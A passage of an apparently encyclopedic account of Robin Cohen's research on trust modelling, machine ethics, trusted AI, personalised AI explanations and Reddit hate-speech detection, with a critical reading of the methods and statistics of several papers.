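Users of social networks similarly have to decide which strangers' messages to believe. The market models do not carry over directly, because a buyer can judge a seller when the goods arrive, while someone who reads a rumour about a vaccine may never find out whether it was true. Agreement with one's own view is then a poor test of reliability, because people who share a mistake will rate each other highly.

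Noel Sardana and Cohen's first model dealt with this by weighing a source's credibility as well as its similarity to the user. The University of Waterloo describes the purpose as coping with "folklore", which presumably means beliefs that circulate in a group whether or not they are true. In 2018 Sardana, Cohen, Zhang and Shuo Chen published a Bayesian model that learns from observations and takes into account what each outcome is worth to the user. Outcomes matter because wrong medical advice can do much more harm than a wrong film recommendation, so the same degree of trust in a source might justify showing its film recommendation but not its medical advice.

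Alexandre Parmentier and Cohen relied more on data. Their approach learns what makes one user trust another from several features of the users and their behaviour, rather than fixing it in advance, and adapts the prediction to the individual. In a 2022 article with three co-authors, they proposed using these predicted trust links to manage misinformation. The idea has an obvious limit, since people often trust sources that mislead them. A system built to fight misinformation needs to work out whom users ought to trust, which is a different task from predicting whom they will trust.

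By 2024 Cohen was also working on judging messages instead of their senders. That year she, Dahlia Shehata and Charles Clarke published a paper on using large language models to evaluate rumours.

### Trust without a formula

In all these market models, a designer chooses the formula that turns evidence into trust. Agents built on language models have no such formula, but they also must decide when to rely on each other. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make that decision.

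In Chen's game, four agents must give a four-part password to escape, and each knows one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, submit a password, or pass. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, a random agent dies. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it reliable or unreliable. Chen measures trust by how much less often the models pay to check than the same model does when it has no memory of earlier games.

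Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when their teammate was always right. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 1.9 to 1.2, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Chen ran only five sequences of games per model in this condition, so the percentages are rough.

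Chen had the scripted teammate fail twice in eleven games, either in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. With a forgetting rate of 0.9, Zhang and Cohen's formula for sellers would give these records almost the same final score, 0.80 for the first and 0.79 for the second, which is slightly lower because one of the failures is more recent. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, against 24% when the failures were apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so clustering the failures changed the target of suspicion rather than its overall level.

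Zhang and Cohen's model also keeps a separate score for each agent, so a failure counts only against the agent responsible. Some language models do not focus their suspicion on the agent that failed. After a single failure in the first game, the share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at the culprit stayed at about a quarter, as expected if they spread their checks evenly over the four puzzles. By contrast, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 7% for its memoryless version.

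Fleming and Cohen's rule about interruptions also applies to checking a teammate, which is worth doing only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. GPT-5.1 checked least and had the best score in every scenario, while Flash checked most and had the worst. In the games where the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that making agents check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That holds for a game in which someone dies whenever the team hesitates, but if waiting did no harm, Flash's caution would have lost it little more than coins.

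## Ethics and trusted AI, 2014–2026

Cohen taught the social effects of computing before she published on them. Students in her undergraduate course "Social Implications of Computing" analysed case studies, and around 2010 she planned to have them do so in small groups. According to the University of Waterloo, she later taught a graduate course on technical solutions to the social problems that computers cause.

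The same interest led to papers with students. *Using computer technology to address the problem of cyberbullying* (Cohen, Lam et al., 2014) had 13 authors, and a 2018 sequel on preventing cyberbullying through education had 18. Cohen's papers rarely have so many authors, which suggests that these were class projects. By 2018 she was also asking how AI systems should behave.

### Proving that a machine is moral

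*Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (2018), by Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, addresses a question from the AI researcher Francesca Rossi. She asked whether anyone can give morals to an AI system that learns from data and cannot readily explain its decisions, and prove that it will do nothing wrong. Cohen was the last of the five authors, all from Waterloo's computer science school.

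They answer no to the question as Rossi put it. Kant and Mill would disagree about many actions, so a proof can only show that an action is right according to a particular ethical theory, and only in a narrow enough setting. They also argue that machines should not be held to a stricter standard than humans. They would therefore allow a machine to do wrong sometimes, give it time to learn before judging it, and require only that most machines in a population follow their society's rules.

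It is reasonable to compare machines with humans on how often they err, but less so on how far their errors spread. A faulty program can make the same mistake in a thousand hospitals at once, while a doctor with poor judgement harms their own patients. The period of grace is also hard to accept. People give children time to learn right from wrong, but don't let them make decisions as serious as how to handle an epidemic, which is the paper's example of a moral decision.

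Shaw and colleagues require a machine's morals to have four qualities. Robustness means the machine can learn the morals of any society, and change its own if it moves to another. Consistency means its principles do not contradict each other. Universality means they can apply to every member of its society. Simplicity means having as few firm principles as possible, so that the machine does not accumulate arbitrary restrictions. The morals of a society that agreed to rob outsiders could have all four qualities, because universality covers only the society's own members.

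#### How many examples a machine needs

The paper treats morals as a function from situations to actions. In the epidemic example, the situation includes how contagious and how deadly a disease is, and the actions include isolating patients and giving them an unsafe vaccine. The machine learns a score for each action and takes the highest-scoring one.

No learning method works well for every possible function, so the designer has to assume something about the kind of rule the machine is looking for. Once there is a fixed set of candidate rules, a standard result gives a sufficient number of examples:

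m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| − ln δ)

Here m is the number of examples and |H| is the number of candidate rules. The machine may err in a share ε of situations, and δ is the accepted chance that training produces a machine with more errors than that. If a rule has 100 parameters with 1,000 possible settings each, ln|H| is 100 × ln 1,000, or about 691. With ε and δ both at 0.01, training requires 100 × (691 + 4.6), or about 69,500 examples. Increasing certainty by lowering δ to one in a million adds only about 900 examples, but increasing accuracy by lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies the total by ten.

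This guarantee holds only if the right moral rule is among the candidates. If it is not, no number of examples will produce it. The guarantee also does not account for how serious each error is. A machine that is wrong in 1% of situations meets the target even if that 1% includes every case in which someone could die.

Someone also has to label each example with the morally best action. By the same calculation, a neural network with 26 million parameters, the size of one Cohen's group built in 2026, would need about 18 billion examples, though in practice far fewer may be enough. Shaw and colleagues admit that finding a suitable model and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

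#### Learning from other agents

They therefore suggest a second approach, in which agents learn from each other. A single agent that moves between groups may keep adapting to the latest one and never learn the morals of the whole society. Several agents can explore different groups at once, each adjusting its own position towards those of the others:

rate of change of xᵢ = sum over the other agents j of αᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

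Here xᵢ is agent i's current position and αᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. If two agents rate an action at 0.2 and 0.8 and give each other equal weight, they meet at 0.5. A known theorem guarantees convergence if the agents are in contact often enough.

When such averaging is impossible, the agents would broadcast what they did in each situation and learn from each other's examples. Shaw and colleagues expect the agents to converge here too, but a theorem about averaging does not prove that neural networks learning from examples will do so.

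Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agents will agree. If 0.8 was the right rating, the agent that started there has become worse. Shaw and colleagues reply that the agents first learn from human data, so the group should settle within the range of human morals. That range is wide, though, and an agent that learns from others can learn their bad habits.

A single consensus may suit nobody if a society contains groups with different morals. The paper's solution is to make the weights depend on trust, using Bayes' rule. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that another is moral. It then sees the other do something that it thinks a moral agent would do with probability 0.8 and an immoral one with probability 0.2. Its new estimate is

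(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

and it gives the other agent more weight. A second such action would raise the estimate to about 0.94. If the first action had been one it disapproved of, with the two probabilities reversed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.2.

A buyer in Zhang and Cohen's market could eventually check a seller by looking at the goods, but an agent here can check others only against its own morals. If two agents disagree on one recurring question, each will judge the other's actions to be wrong, and they will trust each other less and stop learning from each other. Their disagreement can then become permanent, even though plain averaging would have resolved it.

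Shaw and colleagues know that the group can split into clusters and consider this an advantage, because each cluster can suit its own part of society. But universality requires principles that apply to every member of the society, so the clusters meet this requirement only if each one counts as its own society.

#### Checking for contradictions

In the last proposal, the machine checks its own principles. It labels each input of its neural network with a basic statement, such as "the patient consents", and each later node with the logical sentence that fits it best. If the sentences in a layer cannot all be true together, the machine must change or drop a principle.

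This requires nodes with fairly clear meanings, and nothing in the ordinary training of a neural network guarantees them.

A harder problem is that a node usually detects something rather than asserting it. A sensible network might have one node for patients who consent and another for patients who refuse. The sentences for these two nodes cannot both be true of one patient, so the check as described would flag a sound network. It would also pass a machine whose principles were cruel but consistent.

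Shaw and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, that a large network cannot run the check after every update. They reply that people are not perfectly consistent either and have to reconsider only when they notice a contradiction.

None of this existed as a working system. Cohen and her co-authors said they still needed to build measures of moral factors for a training set, a prototype of the consistency checker, and a group of agents to test whether moral behaviour converges. They preferred learning over hand-written rules, which they thought less adaptable and more likely to carry the developer's biases. But Cohen was also an author of *An Architecture for a Military AI System with Ethical Rules* at the same 2018 symposium, so she does not seem to have ruled out written rules.

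### Trusted AI

In 2019 Cohen, Mike Schaekermann, Sihao Liu and Michael Cormier published a five-page paper at AAMAS, *Trusted AI and the Contribution of Trust Modeling in Multiagent Systems*. As the title indicates, it connects two fields in which "trust" means different things. Singh (2018) explained the difference in slides dated 14 July, the day of a trust workshop that Cohen co-chaired in Stockholm. In trusted AI, people treat AI systems as tools and set requirements for them, and the main concern is transparency. In trust between agents, the agents have expectations of each other, and the main concern is accountability.

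*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation involving AI systems, cites the paper. The fields are still only partly connected. Chen wrote in 2026 that trust between AI agents had no standard measure. Kerr and Cohen had built their testbed, TREET, to meet a similar need, but for agents that calculate trust with a formula.

Cohen's views on AI appear mainly in the University of Waterloo's account of her research. It describes partnership between people and AI agents as a "truly critical consideration" for the field. She wants AI systems to be more transparent and wants people to be able to compare competing approaches to trusted AI. That account and the titles of her papers since 2008 don't mention AI regulation or catastrophic risk.

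The same account describes a hope that users will be "more at ease" with AI. This is a weaker aim than giving them good reason to rely on it, because a confident explanation can put someone at ease with a system that is wrong.

### Explanations for different people

In 2022, Cohen, Owen Chambers and Maura Grossman proposed a model in which an AI system chooses how to explain a decision based on the user's personality. Chambers revised and tested the model in *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles* (2023), a master's thesis that Cohen and Grossman supervised.

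The model adds up points to choose what explanation, if any, a user gets. A bad outcome adds 3 and a good one subtracts 3. An important decision adds 1 and an unimportant one subtracts 1. Neuroticism and introversion add 2 each and anxiety about AI adds 1, while the opposite traits subtract the same amounts. A total of −4 or less means no explanation, −3 to −1 a picture, 0 to 3 a bar chart of the factors that influenced the decision, and 4 or more a short explanation in words. The bar chart imitates LIME, an existing method for explaining AI decisions.

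For example, an anxious, neurotic introvert who gets bad news about something important scores 9 and receives an explanation in words. A calm extrovert with no anxiety about AI scores −1 for the same news and receives a picture.

Chambers tested this on 42 Waterloo students. Each read eight scenarios, such as an airport baggage scan or a business loan. For each scenario, they saw all four options and marked every one that would make them confident enough to trust the AI's decision. The model's choice counted as right if the student had marked it. Chambers then paired students with similar personalities and compared the model's choice for one with a random choice for the other. When only one of the two choices was right, it was the model's 102 times and the random one 71 times.

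Chambers concluded that the model was significantly better than chance. The calculation gives the probability of exactly 102 successes in 173, but a sign test uses the probability of a result at least that extreme. Correcting this raises the figure from 0.004 to about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The comparison is a bigger problem. The model chose an acceptable option in 176 of the 336 answers. The table compares this with simpler strategies, using totals calculated from Chambers's counts.

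| Strategy | Acceptable choices out of 336 |
|---|---|
| Always explain in words | 285 |
| Always show the bar chart | 227 |
| Chambers's model | 176 |
| Choose at random (expected) | 172 |
| Always show the picture | 167 |
| Never explain | 9 |

The model was barely better than the average for random choice. Every student was scored once under each method, so the 31-point gap in the paired test means the random choices succeeded only 145 times. The significant result therefore comes mostly from an unusually poor set of random choices.

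Chambers says it is unclear whether the model would beat one that ignored personality. On these data it would not, because always explaining in words was acceptable 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. This does not rule out an effect of personality, because the participants were all university students, and seeing the four options together may have made the shorter ones look inadequate.

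The study also measured whether students felt confident, but did not test whether they could tell when the AI was wrong. Chambers cites earlier research in which more transparent models made it harder for people to notice mistakes. In 2024, Chambers, Cohen, Grossman and two others published another article on using the study's data to judge the model.

### Hate speech on Reddit

With Liam Hebert and Lukasz Golab, Cohen returned to the problem of online abuse. A program that reads one comment at a time can miss the surrounding discussion and the community's customs. In *Predicting Hateful Discussions on Reddit using Graph Transformer Networks and Communal Context*, Hebert, Golab and Cohen (2023) tried to predict where a discussion was heading, so that moderators could act before it turned hateful.

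They collected 333,487 discussions from four Reddit communities. From only the first few levels of replies, a model had to predict how hateful the rest of the discussion would become, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their model could relate any comment to any other in the part it saw, while the comparison model passed information only between neighbouring comments. Their model's average squared error was 28% lower (1.066, compared with 1.485), and 35% lower for the most hateful discussions. The simpler comparison model was slightly better for the least hateful ones. Models trained on a single community had errors between 0.34 and 0.49.

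These results depend on labels that no person checked. Hebert and colleagues calculated each label from an existing hate-speech program's score, the votes on the comment and its parent, and the replies. The comment's own contribution is

0.25 × hate score × votes

with hate scores from −0.7 for harmless to 1.5 for hateful. A harmless comment with −100 votes therefore contributes 17.5, enough on its own for a label of 2. A hateful comment with −100 votes contributes −37.5, which on its own gives a label of 0. The authors wanted to treat hatred that a community encourages as worse than hatred it rejects. That is sensible, but the formula also treats unpopular politeness as hateful.

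This may help explain a later finding. *Qualitative Analysis of a Graph Transformer Approach to Addressing Hate Speech* (2023), by the same three authors and Hong Yi Chen, reports that context prevented false alarms and missed cases, but that debates often got high hate scores even when mostly civil. *Multi-Modal Discussion Transformer* (Hebert, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's next system, which reads images as well as text because many of the discussions were about an image or an article.

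Wloch, Hebert and colleagues (2026) trained GASTON, the newest system, on 6.4 million posts and comments from 6,132 Reddit communities. It represents each community by who posts in it. In one test, a user in a community for teenagers gives their age and Snapchat name. A program that reads only the text flags nothing, while GASTON flags a breach of the community's rules on sharing personal information.

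GASTON scored 0.971 at detecting broken rules on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The text-only program scored 0.696, but GASTON's score was only slightly higher than the 0.961 of OMCA, an earlier system that also uses community information. The gap was smaller for hate speech, where GASTON scored 0.920 and OMCA 0.916. Simpler programs did better than GASTON on two smaller datasets, for stress and for toxicity.

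GASTON's advantage over OMCA is clearest in communities where hatred is normal. OMCA starts with the average of what a community's members write, so a hateful comment can look ordinary there. GASTON starts with the other communities where those members post. In a forum that Reddit later banned, it caught hateful comments that OMCA missed. But it does this partly by more readily labelling borderline comments from such communities as hateful, which could disadvantage someone who goes there to argue back.

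Hebert, Golab and Cohen had suggested that moderators use the scores to decide what to deal with first, and that users choose how much hostility to see. Wloch and colleagues say they want to help users understand the communities they enter rather than develop "enhanced censorship capabilities", but a platform could use the same scores for either purpose.
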